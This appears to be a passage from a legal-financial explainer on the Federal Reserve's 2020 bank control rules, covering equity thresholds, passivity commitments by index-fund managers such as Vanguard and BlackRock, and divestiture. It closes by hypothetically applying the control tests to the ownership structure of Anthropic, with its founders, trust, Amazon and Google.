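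Voting and nonvoting common stock count as one class here, so an investor with few votes can still exceed the limit. Suppose a company has 100 voting and 100 nonvoting common shares, all of equal economic value, and no preferred stock. An investor with 9 voting and 60 nonvoting shares has 9 percent of the votes but 34.5 percent of total equity (69 of 200 shares), so the Board presumes that the investor has control. With 57 nonvoting shares, the investor would have 33 percent and be below the limit. If each nonvoting share had twice the economic value of a voting share, it would count as two shares, and the investor with 60 of them would have 43 percent (129 of 300).

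An investor counts shares that its subsidiaries hold, but not a portion of the shares held by companies in which it has a smaller stake. The 2019 proposal would have counted that portion too. For example, an investor might own 10 percent of a bank's equity directly, and 10 percent of the equity of a parent company that controls the bank and owns half of the bank's equity. The proposal would have counted this as 15 percent of the bank's equity, while the final rule counts it as 10 percent.

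An investor has to calculate its percentage of the target's total equity only when it acquires more equity, not when it sells shares or when the target buys back shares or loses money. The proposal would have required a recalculation after a sale too, so a shareholder could have sold some of its shares and found that its percentage had gone up because the target's equity had shrunk since its last purchase.

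### Start-ups with accumulated losses

Start-ups often raise money by selling preferred stock and then spend it for years before they make a profit. Their losses reduce the equity attributed to the common stock and can push it below zero. Under the Board's first explanation of the formula, this made the preferred shareholders' share of total equity look much larger than it was.

Suppose a start-up has $8 billion of preferred stock and a deficit of $5 billion on its common stock, so its shareholders' equity is $3 billion. An investor that owns a fifth of the preferred stock has $1.6 billion of equity, which is 53 percent of the total and well over the one-third limit. Commenters called this result wrong because the losses reduced the company's equity but not the investor's. Five such investors would together have 267 percent. Cleary Gottlieb gave an example in which two groups of preferred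 shareholders, each with $200,000 of stock, both appeared to own 100 percent of the same company.

Even a small investor's percentage could be too high. If the deficit in the first example had been $7 billion, an investor with a tenth of the preferred stock would have had $0.8 billion out of $1 billion, or 80 percent. It could have faced a presumption of control even with less than 5 percent of the votes, no board seat and no contracts. Cleary Gottlieb warned that this could block banks from making even small investments in young financial technology companies. Some lawyers had previously measured total equity by how much money each investor put in. The firm said the Board's staff had not objected to that method in some of the few such investments they reviewed.

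Commenters suggested leaving a start-up's accumulated losses out of the calculation, exempting start-ups for several years, or measuring each investor's stake in terms of common shares. The Board adopted none of these. It replied that its method was effective, well understood and easy to apply, but did not discuss the problem of losses.

The Federal Reserve Board's staff solved most of the problem in an FAQ answer posted on 30 September 2020 and revised in March 2021. They said the denominator should be the sum of all holders' equity under the formula, with negative amounts counted as zero. In the first example, the common shareholders have zero and the preferred shareholders have $8 billion. The investor therefore has $1.6 billion out of $8 billion, or 20 percent, and the Board doesn't presume control. An investor with less than a third of every class now always has less than a third of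 the total.

Like the staff's other answers on control, this one is only an interpretation. The staff had room for it because the regulation does not define the term "Issuer Shareholders' Equity". But when the Board proposed the formula, it described the denominator as the company's total shareholders' equity under US accounting rules, which would be $3 billion in the example. The staff's reading gives far more sensible results, but an investor that relies on it has less protection than if the Board had changed the regulation.

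The new method can still overstate a stake because it uses balance-sheet values. In Cleary Gottlieb's example, each group of preferred shareholders counts as holding 50 percent of the equity instead of 100, which is still over the limit. Suppose, too, that a start-up's preferred stock could convert into half of its common shares. An investor with 35 percent of the preferred stock would own 17.5 percent of the company after conversion. But if accumulated losses have wiped out the common equity on the balance sheet, the formula puts the investor's stake at 35 percent, even if the founders' common shares would sell for billions of dollars. Measuring the stake in common shares, as some commenters proposed, would have avoided this overstatement.

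### Debt that counts as equity, and equity that counts as debt

An investor might try to avoid the one-third limit by putting in some of its money as a loan that works like a share. The Board can therefore count debt as equity if the two are functionally equivalent. It looks at features such as these:

- an extremely long term
- a rank below the company's other debts
- treatment as equity under tax or accounting rules, or as capital under bank regulation
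- too little equity beneath the debt when the company issued it
- terms that differ from the market's

None of these features is decisive alone, and the Board expects to reclassify debt as equity only in unusual circumstances, to prevent evasion. When it does, it adds the principal to both the investor's equity and the company's total equity. Suppose an investor holds $30 million of a company's $100 million of equity and also lends the company $10 million. If the Board counted the loan as equity, the investor's share would rise from 30 percent to 36.4 percent ($40 million of $110 million), and the Board would presume control. The Board can also count other interests, such as a contractual right to a share of the company's profits, at their market value.

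Commenters complained that this standard was vague, and Cleary Gottlieb agreed. The rule doesn't say how long a loan must last, or how much equity must rank below it, for the loan to avoid counting as equity. The firm also noted that the Board hadn't addressed a request to confirm that ordinary subordinated debt, which ranks below a company's other debts, wouldn't count as equity unless it had another equity-like feature.

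At a commenter's request, the final rule also lets shares count as debt, and so drop out of the calculation, if they have features such as a limited term, a fixed return, the protections that lenders usually get, or treatment as debt under tax or accounting rules. For example, preferred stock that paid 6 percent a year and that the company had to buy back after five years could plausibly qualify. The Board expects to use this exception rarely and tells companies to consult the Board or its staff before relying on it. Some instruments have both debt-like and equity-like features, such as a share with a fixed return that also counts as bank capital, and the rule doesn't explain which should prevail.

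### Contracts to manage a company

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), the Board presumes control if an investor has an agreement that lets it direct, or exercise "significant influence or discretion" over, the target's general management, overall operations, or core business or policy decisions. The presumption also covers an "understanding", so the agreement doesn't have to be a formal contract. The investor doesn't need any shares, but if it has less than 5 percent of the votes, the Act's presumption of noncontrol conflicts with this one.

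The rule's examples are a general partner, a trustee and the managing member of a limited liability company. All three run a business because of their position, even if other people own almost all of it. The 2020 rule slightly extended an older regulation's presumption about management contracts to name more kinds of agreement, and nobody commented on it specifically.

A limiting contractual right restricts the target's decisions, while a management contract lets the investor make or shape them. The difference matters most to an investor with less than 5 percent of the votes, because the presumption on limiting contractual rights doesn't apply to it. The Board would presume control if such an investor had a contract to set a bank's lending policy, but not if it could veto the bank's mergers and its choice of chief executive. The Board didn't say how many vetoes amount to management. Cleary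 Gottlieb thought even significant vetoes were unlikely to be enough unless they were so pervasive that the investor began to resemble a general partner.

The presumption doesn't cover contracts to give investment advice. A separate presumption applies to an adviser that holds at least 5 percent of the votes or 25 percent of the total equity in a fund it advises. An adviser that organised and sponsored the fund has a year before this presumption applies, because a new fund's sponsor usually has to provide the initial money itself.

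### Accounting consolidation

A company consolidates another when it reports the other's assets, debts and results in its own accounts, as if they were one business. The Board presumes that an investor controls any company it consolidates under generally accepted accounting principles, the standard US accounting rules. In most cases this presumption adds nothing, because the usual reason for consolidation is that the investor holds a majority of the votes, which is already control under the Act.

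The presumption matters mainly for what accountants call variable interest entities, which a company may have to consolidate without owning any shares. US accounting rules require this in two situations:

- The company has the power to direct the activities that most affect the entity's economic performance, and it also stands to bear losses or receive benefits that could be significant.
- The company controls the entity by contract.

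Suppose a bank helps set up an entity that buys unpaid invoices from the bank's customers and pays for them by selling short-term debt to investors. The bank chooses which invoices the entity buys and promises to cover most of the losses. Even if a charity owns all the entity's shares, the bank would probably have to include the entity in its consolidated financial statements, and the Board would then presume that the bank controls it.

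Many commenters opposed this presumption. They said the accounting test for these entities didn't match the Board's idea of controlling influence, and that another body had written the test for other purposes and could change it. Some asked for exceptions for particular arrangements, including entities like the one in the example. The Board kept the presumption without exceptions. It argued that a company that has to consolidate such an entity must have a substantial ability to direct it, that the entity would often fall under another presumption anyway, such as the one on management contracts, and that using existing accounts would save companies work.

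The Board's argument about power is sound, because the accounting test requires both a financial stake and power over the entity's most important activities. But a new accounting standard could change an investor's status even if the investor did nothing, and the Board rejected several other requests for that same reason.

The presumption applies only to investors that use US accounting rules. But the Board has warned that it is likely to have concerns if an investor consolidates a company under another system, especially one with a similar test. Otherwise a foreign bank could report a company as part of its group and tell the Board that it didn't control the company.

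The Board also considered a presumption of control based on the equity method of accounting, under which an investor reports its share of another company's profit or loss without consolidating the company. Commenters objected that this would in practice have lowered the voting threshold for control from 25 percent to 20. The Board rejected the presumption because use of the equity method indicates a substantial relationship between two companies but is less closely tied to the Board's view of controlling influence than consolidation is.

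## Passivity commitments and giving up control

A passivity commitment is an investor's written promise to a regulator not to influence a company it holds shares in. The investor gives up in advance the board seats, vetoes and contracts that the tiered presumptions cover, and in return the regulator agrees not to treat the investor's shares as control.

For many years the Board asked investors for these promises in a largely standard form. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits and supervises state-chartered banks outside the Federal Reserve System, has used similar terms. In the FDIC's *Passivity Agreement* (2019), the fund manager Vanguard promised that at the banks concerned it would not:

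- direct the management or policies, or try to
- seek a seat on the board of directors, or a job at the bank for any of its own people
- propose candidates for director
- ask other shareholders for their proxies on any matter
- try to influence decisions on matters such as dividends, lending, prices, staff, new business or mergers
- sell shares, or threaten to, as a way of getting the bank to do something
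- do business with the bank, apart from a few listed types

The Federal Reserve Board sets similar conditions for fund managers. Its *Statement Regarding Status of Certain Investment Funds and their Portfolio Investments* (2025) also rules out board seats and attempts to influence a bank's dividends, loans, investments, prices, staffing or operations.

In return, the investor mainly gets certainty. The Board's general counsel issues a legal opinion that lets a fund manager acquire up to 15 percent of a bank's shares, and in some cases 20 percent or more, without filing under the Bank Holding Company Act, the Home Owners' Loan Act or the Change in Bank Control Act. The manager keeps its dividends and any gain in the share price, and can usually still vote its shares.

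### The Board's change of practice in 2020

The 2020 rule made most of these promises unnecessary. Investors could now compare their voting stakes and other ties with published limits, so the Board stopped routinely asking for the standard commitments. It also offered relief to investors that had already signed them, who would otherwise have faced stricter limits than new investors. For example, promises like Vanguard's ruled out proxy campaigns against a merger and threats to sell shares, both of which the 2020 rule allows.

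The Board kept commitments for mutual fund groups, special situations, and employee stock ownership plans, which hold a company's shares for its workers. The exception for fund groups has mattered most. McKernan (2024), in *Monitoring Covered Fund Complexes’ Compliance with Passivity Commitments and Other Conditions*, cites letters about such commitments from the Board's general counsel to Vanguard in November 2019 and to BlackRock, the largest fund manager, in December 2020, about two months after the 2020 rule took effect.

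### Index funds and the 10 percent line

An index fund buys the shares on a published list, such as the S&P 500, in roughly the proportions the list gives. Its manager doesn't pick banks, but as savers put more money into index funds, the manager's share of every bank on the list grows. Jonathan McKernan, then a Republican member of the FDIC's board, cited estimates by the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together held a median stake of 21.9 percent in S&P 500 companies at the end of 2021. That came to 24.9 percent of the votes cast at annual meetings, because many other shareholders don't vote.

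Vanguard and BlackRock also hold large stakes in smaller banks. MONTCO.Today's *Malvern-Based Vanguard Pens Agreement to Address Concerns Over Growing Too Powerful* (2025) reported that Vanguard held close to or more than 9 percent of hundreds of US banks. BlackRock held more than 10 percent of 39 community and regional banks, according to Retail Banker International.

The FDIC is interested in these stakes because the Change in Bank Control Act requires anyone acquiring control of a bank to give the regulator 60 days' notice. The Act defines control as 25 percent or more of a class of voting securities, or the power to direct a bank's management or policies. McKernan (2024) explains in *Monitoring Covered Fund Complexes' Compliance with Passivity Commitments* that the FDIC presumes control at 10 percent if the bank's shares are registered with the securities regulator, as a listed bank's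 normally are, or if nobody else has a larger stake. The investor can rebut the presumption, for example by promising to remain passive.

This threshold is much lower than the 2020 rule's, which attaches no presumption of control to a 10 percent stake alone. The consequences are also much lighter, since the investor must file a notice but doesn't become a bank holding company. Even so, advance notice is awkward for an index fund, which can't match its index if it has to wait 60 days to buy shares in a newly added bank.

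According to McKernan, several fund managers had also proposed to hold as much as 24.9 percent of some banks' parent companies and to have representatives on those companies' boards, without regulators treating them as controlling the banks. Commitments that bar board seats would not allow that kind of investment.

### Vanguard's agreements of 2019 and 2024

Vanguard replaced its 2019 promises with the FDIC's *Investor Passivity Agreement* (2024) on 27 December 2024. The table compares the two.

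| Term | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Holdings covered | FDIC-supervised banks and their parents in which Vanguard has at least 10 but less than 15 percent | All its voting shares in FDIC-supervised banks and their parents |
| Size limits | Below 15 percent in total, and below 10 percent for any one fund | The same, unless Vanguard files a notice |
| Conduct barred | The list at the start of this section | Almost the same list, plus shareholder proposals |
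| Business with the bank | Listed types only, with caps on deposits and debt | Any ordinary business on market terms |
| Votes above 10 percent | Must mirror the other votes, or go unused | No special limit |
| Yearly reporting | Certificate of compliance and list of covered holdings | Certificate, list of stakes of 9 percent or more, new compliance policies, any deviations, and joint work with other managers on these banks |
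| Reporting of problems | No separate duty | Within 60 days of discovering a breach of its compliance policies, or of reaching 10 or 15 percent without filing a notice |
| Monitoring | No audit or record-keeping terms | Internal audit every year, outside audit every third year, and minutes of meetings with banks' leaders kept for seven years |
| Ending the agreement | When Vanguard holds no shares or debt of any covered bank | On 120 days' notice from either side |

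Under both agreements, the FDIC's main remedy if Vanguard breaks a term is an enforcement action, which it can bring because the agreements are "written agreements" under federal banking law. The 2019 agreement also said the FDIC might view a breach as a violation of the Change in Bank Control Act.

Banking Dive described the 2024 agreement as stricter, and its monitoring terms are. Previously, Vanguard mainly certified its own compliance once a year. The FDIC can now ask for the minutes of any meeting between Vanguard and a bank's directors or senior managers, and for any other information it reasonably needs to check compliance.

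On conduct, however, the 2024 agreement is looser in two ways. First, it does not cap Vanguard's deposits at a bank or its holdings of the bank's debt securities. In 2019, Vanguard's deposits could not exceed 2 percent of the bank's total deposits or $500,000, whichever was greater, and it had to hold less than a quarter of the bank's debt securities.

The other change, to voting, matters more. Suppose Vanguard holds 14 million of a bank's 100 million shares and opposes a merger that needs a majority. The other shareholders cast 50 million votes for it and 36 million against. Under the 2019 agreement, Vanguard could vote 10 million shares as it liked, so it could bring the count to 50 million for and 46 million against. It had to split its remaining 4 million shares in proportion to that count, so the merger would pass by about 52 million to 48 million. Under the 2024 agreement, Vanguard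 can cast all 14 million votes against the merger, which would then fail on a tie.

The 2024 agreement also expressly lets Vanguard vote on proposals and talk to management to evaluate them. Vanguard may vote on a bank's merger but must not try to influence the bank's decision to merge. These terms are compatible only if voting doesn't count as trying to influence the decision, and the agreement doesn't define the difference.

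### BlackRock and the FDIC

The push for tougher monitoring began in early 2024 but failed at first. In April, McKernan proposed that FDIC staff assess every year whether the large index-fund managers controlled any bank the agency supervised. Rohit Chopra, a Democrat who sat on the FDIC's board as head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, had a rival plan. According to regreport.info's *Competing proposals to change rules on Bank Control Act withdrawn* (2024), neither proposal received a third vote from the five directors.

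In July, McKernan proposed suspending the existing agreements at the end of October. To rebut the presumption of control for new purchases, a manager would have to make fresh commitments that the FDIC could monitor, for example through reports from an outside auditor. In the same month, the FDIC proposed a rule to end an exemption under which a buyer of shares in a bank's parent company need not notify the FDIC if the Federal Reserve reviews a notice of the purchase.

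BlackRock opposed the rule in a comment letter, *Amendment to Regulations Implementing the Change in Bank Control Act* (2024). Banking Dive reported that the company and investment industry groups argued that FDIC agreements would duplicate the Federal Reserve's oversight, raise compliance costs and make bank shares less attractive. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, also argued that the FDIC had no authority over investments in the voting stock of bank holding companies.

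The complaint about duplication is partly fair, because BlackRock had already made commitments to the Federal Reserve. But the FDIC's exemption is based on the Federal Reserve reviewing a notice, and there is no notice to review when the Federal Reserve accepts a passivity commitment instead. The FDIC may then ask for a notice itself, though in recent years it typically hasn't. If neither agency reviews a notice, an investor can acquire more than 10 percent of a bank just by promising to stay passive. A joint agreement, with one set of reports for both agencies, could fix this.

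In early December 2024, BlackRock offered the FDIC its own draft, without the compliance measures that Vanguard later accepted. On the day Vanguard signed, the FDIC gave BlackRock until 10 January. BlackRock called this unrealistic and asked for 31 March, but the FDIC extended the deadline only to 10 February. According to unnamed sources cited in American Banker's *FDIC grants BlackRock extension to strike deal on bank control*, missing that date too could lead to a formal investigation, in which the FDIC could subpoena the firm.

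That deadline also passed without a deal. On 12 February, *BlackRock hopes to end dispute with FDIC over bank stakes* (Johnson and Brush, 2025) reported that the two sides were negotiating with no new deadline, and that some people involved thought a deal could come within weeks. By then, McKernan and Chopra, the two directors who had pushed hardest, had left the FDIC's board.

On 3 March the FDIC (2025) withdrew its proposed rule, for reasons similar to BlackRock's. The agency said the rule would have required "duplicative notices" and could have discouraged investment in banks (quoted in Vedder Price, *FDIC Withdraws Proposed Rules Related to Change in Bank Control Act*, 2025).

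It is unclear whether BlackRock ever signed an agreement with the FDIC, and if so on what terms. BlackRock's annual report, filed in February 2026, doesn't mention one in its section on US banking regulation. This is only weak evidence that there was no agreement, because that section doesn't mention BlackRock's commitments to the Federal Reserve either.

Unless either side has ended it, Vanguard's agreement requires a second yearly report by 27 December 2026. The three-year cycle of outside audits does not start until December 2027. The Federal Reserve also still relies on passivity commitments. Its 2025 statement lets banks lend to companies in which a passive fund manager has a large stake, even where Regulation O's limits on insider loans would otherwise restrict such lending. The manager must generally hold less than 15 percent of the bank, or less than 20 percent if it has a letter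 from the Board that allows at least that much and its funds meet further limits. The statement expires on 1 January 2027 unless the Board extends it or finishes revising Regulation O first.

### Whether a regulator could detect a breach

Some promises are easy to check. The bank, and usually the public, can see whether an investor takes a seat on the board, nominates a rival candidate for director, submits a shareholder proposal or runs a proxy campaign. Large managers must also disclose their shareholdings.

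Private pressure is much harder to detect. Suppose a fund manager tells a bank's chief executive that it is "disappointed" with the dividend and hasn't decided how to vote on her pay. If the bank then raises the dividend, the manager may have broken its promise, but only the people at the meeting would know what was said. The bank has little reason to report one of its largest shareholders. Vanguard must keep minutes, which would help, but it writes them itself.

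McKernan wanted the FDIC to look for this kind of pressure. Under his April plan, it would have examined managers' meetings with banks, including any hint that the managers might withhold votes. It would also have examined their voting guidelines, coordination with one another, and any attempts to influence lending, dividends or lobbying. The first review would have covered 2019 to 2023. The FDIC could already take depositions and issue subpoenas if it suspected that someone had acquired control without notice, but it relied mainly on the managers' own certificates.

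Neither of McKernan's memos cites a case in which the FDIC found or penalised a breach, although such a case would have helped his argument. This could mean that managers keep their promises, or equally that the FDIC had little chance of discovering breaches because it relied on certificates.

Even with full information, a regulator would have to decide what counts as influence. Michael Hsu, who headed the agency that supervises national banks and also sat on the FDIC's board, observed that the line between voting, stewardship and control "can be blurry", according to American Banker's *FDIC, Vanguard reach agreement over large stakes in U.S. banks*. ("Stewardship" is the industry's term for voting and talking to companies on behalf of a fund's investors.)

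The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US securities markets, drew a sharper line in 2025 for its own rules on disclosing large stakes. As BlackRock's annual report describes the guidance, a shareholder may be influencing control if it "exerts pressure on management" to take specific measures or change a policy. That would cover the remark about the dividend if the chief executive could reasonably take it as a threat. It is less clear whether the guidance covers a manager's published policy of voting against directors who sit on too many boards. A bank's directors might resign from other boards to comply, even if the manager never contacted them.

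### Evidence that passive shareholders have influence

When Vanguard signed its new agreement, *Statement by Director Jonathan McKernan on Monitoring the Passivity of Index Fund* (McKernan, 2024) cited a "growing body of academic work" that raised doubts about whether index-fund managers are truly passive. It mentioned claims that they had pushed environmental and social agendas at public companies. BlackRock denies that it directs the management of banks.

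Studies of companies in general disagree about how much influence index funds have. Appel, Gormley and Keim, in *Passive Investors, Not Passive Owners* (2016), compared companies near the boundary between two stock indexes, where a small difference in size leads to a large difference in how much index funds own. Companies with more passive ownership had more independent directors and fewer defences against takeovers, which suggests that index funds change how companies govern themselves. Heath, Macciocchi, Michaely and Ringgenberg, in *Do Index Funds Monitor?* (2022), found that index funds were less likely than actively managed funds to vote against management on contentious issues, and found no evidence that they engaged effectively with companies, in public or in private.

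For banks, most of the debate concerns competition. A manager that owns shares in all the banks in a town gains little if one bank takes customers from another. In *Ultimate Ownership and Bank Competition* (2022), Azar, Raina and Schmalz measured the concentration of local banking markets, taking shared owners into account. Customers in markets that were more concentrated by this measure paid higher fees and earned less on deposits. The usual measure, which ignores who owns the banks, did not explain these differences. But in *The Effect of Common Ownership on Profits* (2018), Gramlich and Grundl, two Federal Reserve economists, tested in many ways whether common ownership affects bank profits. Their estimates were mostly small and centred roughly on zero.

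These findings don't establish that fund managers control banks in the sense of the Bank Holding Company Act. More independent directors and higher deposit fees fall far short of one company running another. The competition studies also suggest a limit to passivity commitments. If shared ownership reduces competition, it may be because bank executives know who their shareholders are and what would benefit them. A promise not to talk to executives about prices wouldn't prevent that.

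The commitments are better suited to the narrower purpose of stopping a large shareholder from taking open steps toward control, such as placing directors or running a proxy campaign. A manager that took those steps would be publicly breaking a written promise.

### How a company gives up control

A company that already controls a bank faces a stricter standard than a new investor. Under the 2020 rule, the Board presumes that the company still has control if it controlled the bank at any time in the past two years and keeps 15 percent or more of any class of the bank's voting securities. The company can rebut this presumption, which applies even if it has no directors at the bank and no contracts or other business with it.

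Suppose a company with 40 percent of a bank sells 22 percent to many small investors and keeps 18 percent. For the next two years, the Board will presume that the company still controls the bank. A new investor that bought 18 percent on the same day and had no other ties to the bank would face no presumption of control. The former controller could avoid the two-year presumption by keeping only 14.9 percent, but the ordinary tiers would still apply to its remaining ties.

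The Board makes an exception if someone unconnected with the former controller holds a majority of the voting securities. If a company that owned 70 percent of a bank sold 52 percent to one unrelated buyer, it could keep the remaining 18 percent without triggering this presumption. A majority owner can replace the directors and, through them, the managers whom the seller chose.

This exception is unusual because the tiered presumptions ignore other shareholders, partly so that an investor's status doesn't change when the investor has done nothing. That concern is weaker here because a company that sells control in a single deal knows who the buyer is and how much the buyer will own, although the buyer could later sell to the public within the two years.

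The reasoning behind the presumption goes back to *American Gas and Electric v. SEC* (1943), another case under the Public Utility Holding Company Act. Electric Bond and Share had organised American Gas and Electric and dominated it for years, but by the time of the case held less than a fifth of its votes. American Gas asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to declare that it was no longer a subsidiary. The Commission refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal. Influence built up over years of control can continue after the parent sells its shares, because the executives may owe their careers to the former parent and be used to consulting it.

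The argument also applies to banks, because a bank's managers may be just as loyal to a former parent as a power company's. It doesn't explain why the loyalty should fade after two years, or why it should matter at 15 percent but not at 14.9. The two-year period does match the one for former employees in the rule on director representatives.

Besides the presumption, two older Federal Reserve policy statements cover divestiture and continued control. Both remain in effect except where the 2020 rule supersedes them.

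## How the tests would classify today's owners of frontier AI developers

The Bank Holding Company Act does not apply to AI developers, because they aren't banks, so applying its tests to their owners is purely hypothetical. The tests need little adaptation, though, because the Board already uses them when a banking group buys part of a nonbank business.

Some developers have disclosed much more than others. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to publish its charter and many of its contracts when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published less, and its fullest account of its ownership dates from October 2025.

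### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, which Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes as follows.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | One per share | Yes |
| F | A company of the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1 percent of the general vote | No |
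| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the directors, but has no general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | On a few matters only | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |

The trust is a body of outside trustees that Anthropic set up to keep the company to its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. It elects four of the seven directors, so it appears to meet the director test. However, *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) notes that one of the four seats needs an additional approval. If whoever gives that approval can reject the trust's candidate, the trust can freely choose only three directors, which is less than a majority.

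The trust would still meet the voting test. Class T shares elect directors, so they are voting securities, and they don't vote with the other shares, so they form a separate class. The trust holds all of that class, which is enough to meet the test even though the shares are worth nothing and the filing denies the trust any authority over strategy and day-to-day management, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*.

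The founders' company, Founder LLC, meets the voting test differently. Its Class F share votes together with the Class A shares, so the two probably count as one class under Regulation Y. The LLC owns only one of billions of shares but casts 50.1 percent of the votes, and the regulation uses whichever percentage is higher. The LLC doesn't meet the director test, because shareholders elect only three of the seven directors in the general vote.

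*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes two limits on the founders' share. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote it, its votes split the same way as the public's. This limit doesn't take the LLC outside the test, because the LLC can cast the votes whenever most of its members agree. The share also lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the LLC for 90 days, in which case the LLC would lose control without selling anything.

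Anthropic therefore has two controllers, which the Act allows. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. That might make the trust the weaker controller in a serious dispute, but it wouldn't change either result, because the trust holds its class of shares today and the founders can't overrule it alone.

The tests would have given a different result before the public offering. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that holders of voting preferred stock elected one director by themselves. Their shares therefore formed a separate class, and any investment firm with a quarter of them would have controlled Anthropic under the statute.

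#### Whether the trust is a company

The Act applies only to companies. Founder LLC is clearly one, but the trust is harder to classify. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it called it a "purpose trust" under Delaware law, which means it serves a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries. It isn't obviously a business trust, because it runs no business and its shares carry no right to profits. It would still be a company under the Act's rule for other trusts, unless its terms limit its life, for example to 25 years.

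Until the public offering, outsiders couldn't check those terms. Four days before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, described the trust as opaque and its rules as undisclosed. The trust agreement is now among the 33 exhibits listed in Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026). According to Lichtenberg, Class T has no expiry date, which suggests the trust is meant to be permanent. If so, it is a company under banking law and would need approval to control a bank. A clause ending the trust in 2048 would take it outside the definition of a company without changing anything it does before then.

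Nobody else appears to control the trust. The trustees, who include former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, choose their own successors by majority vote for renewable one-year terms, and only have to notify a committee of Anthropic's board. Anthropic (2026) says they hold no equity. The Bank Holding Company Act doesn't cover them because they are individuals. But if Anthropic were a savings association, the stricter Home Owners' Loan Act would treat each trustee as controlling it.

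### Amazon and Google as shareholders in Anthropic

Amazon and Google each own enough of Anthropic that an investor with the same stake in a bank would have to consider the Board's rules carefully. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites the final prospectus, which lists 1.94 billion shares for Amazon, or 14.6 percent of the stock, and 1.77 billion for Google, or 13.4 percent. All of these are Class N shares, which have no general vote.

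On a simple reading, neither company controls Anthropic. Neither has any voting securities, so the Act presumes that neither has control. The 2020 rule's limits on board seats, contracts and business ties don't apply to an investor with less than 5 percent of the votes. The one-third limit on total equity does apply, but both stakes are well below it.

The look-through could reverse this result. According to Anthropic, Class N stock "will generally convert" to Class A if its holder sells it to an unaffiliated third party. The look-through counts such stock as voting unless its terms let it gain votes only through certain kinds of transfer, such as a widespread public offering. Anthropic's summary of Class N mentions no such limits. If the charter has none either, Amazon could sell a 10 percent block to one friendly buyer, who would get the votes, and Amazon's shares would count as voting.

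Amazon also has notes that it can convert into more shares. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the total claim under the notes at 1.84 billion shares, part of which seems to have converted when Anthropic went public. Converting the rest would bring Amazon to about 3.48 billion shares, or 23.6 percent of the company. The notes can convert only while Amazon's stake is at or below 12 percent. It is unclear how this fits with a stake of 14.6 percent, though the two figures may use different bases. The unconverted shares would still count in the calculation because Amazon can waive the 12 percent cap. Lichtenberg reports that Amazon chose not to waive it for the public offering.

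The 23.6 percent figure is a share of all Anthropic's stock. For the voting test, the total should include the voting shares and whatever Amazon itself could convert, but not the nonvoting shares of other holders:

- Amazon's 3.48 billion shares are 23.6 percent of about 14.75 billion.
- Taking out Google's 1.77 billion nonvoting shares leaves about 12.98 billion.
- Amazon's percentage is then 3.48 ÷ 12.98, or 26.8 percent.

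Extra shares sold by the underwriters would lower this figure slightly, and excluding the other nonvoting holders would raise it. Either way, Amazon would be above 25 percent and would control Anthropic under the statute, with no chance to rebut the finding. In practice it would have far less power, because the founders' share takes half of the general vote and Amazon would cast only about 13 percent even after converting everything.

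By the same method, Google has a little over 15 percent of Anthropic. That is too little to meet the voting test, but it puts Google in the highest tier of the 2020 rule, where business worth 2 percent of the target's revenue or expenses creates a presumption of control. Google's business with Anthropic is far above that threshold. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033, an average of about $16.5 billion a year. It has also promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years.

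Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent, according to Bloomberg figures that Mowshowitz cites. That implies expenses of about $15 billion for the quarter, or $60 billion a year at that rate. Google's average would be about 28 percent of this and Amazon's about 18 percent. These percentages are only rough, because the spending won't be even and the rule looks at the previous fiscal year, but both are so far above the limit that the imprecision hardly matters.

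The cloud companies also resell Claude. Sales through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) explains that the marketplaces bill customers, collect the money and pass it on to Anthropic after taking a fee. The 2020 rule doesn't settle whether all of this revenue counts as business with the cloud companies, or only the fee.

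#### Rights in the contracts

Neither Amazon nor Google seems to have a seat on Anthropic's board. The trust and the general vote fill all seven seats, and Class N shareholders take no part in either. In March 2025, *The New York Times* reported from court documents that Google had no votes, no board seats and no right to send an observer, and that it could own at most 15 percent of the company. Some limit still applies, because Google's purchase of shares alongside the public offering could be reduced if it crossed an ownership threshold in the contract, with a note making up the difference.

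Vetoes are harder to rule out because, as Rijo found, large parts of the commercial agreements are blacked out, including the revenue targets behind Google's funding and the amounts of computing capacity behind Amazon's. The 2020 rule counts a duty to meet a financial target as a limiting contractual right. Google's targets probably don't qualify, because they seem to be conditions for further funding. If Anthropic missed one, it would go without some of Google's money but wouldn't be in breach. Limiting rights matter here only if Google's shares count as voting. If they don't, even a long list of vetoes would not create a presumption of control unless it amounted to managing the company.

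Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes instead of rent. The notes normally pay 9 percent interest, or 13 percent if issued during what the agreement calls a breach period. Broadcom also bought about $1 billion of Class N stock when Anthropic went public. Because that is less than a tenth of 1 percent of the company, the tiers don't apply, however much Anthropic depends on the equipment. As Zinner says, the existence of such contract rights doesn't show that a supplier has used them to apply pressure.

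### The OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft

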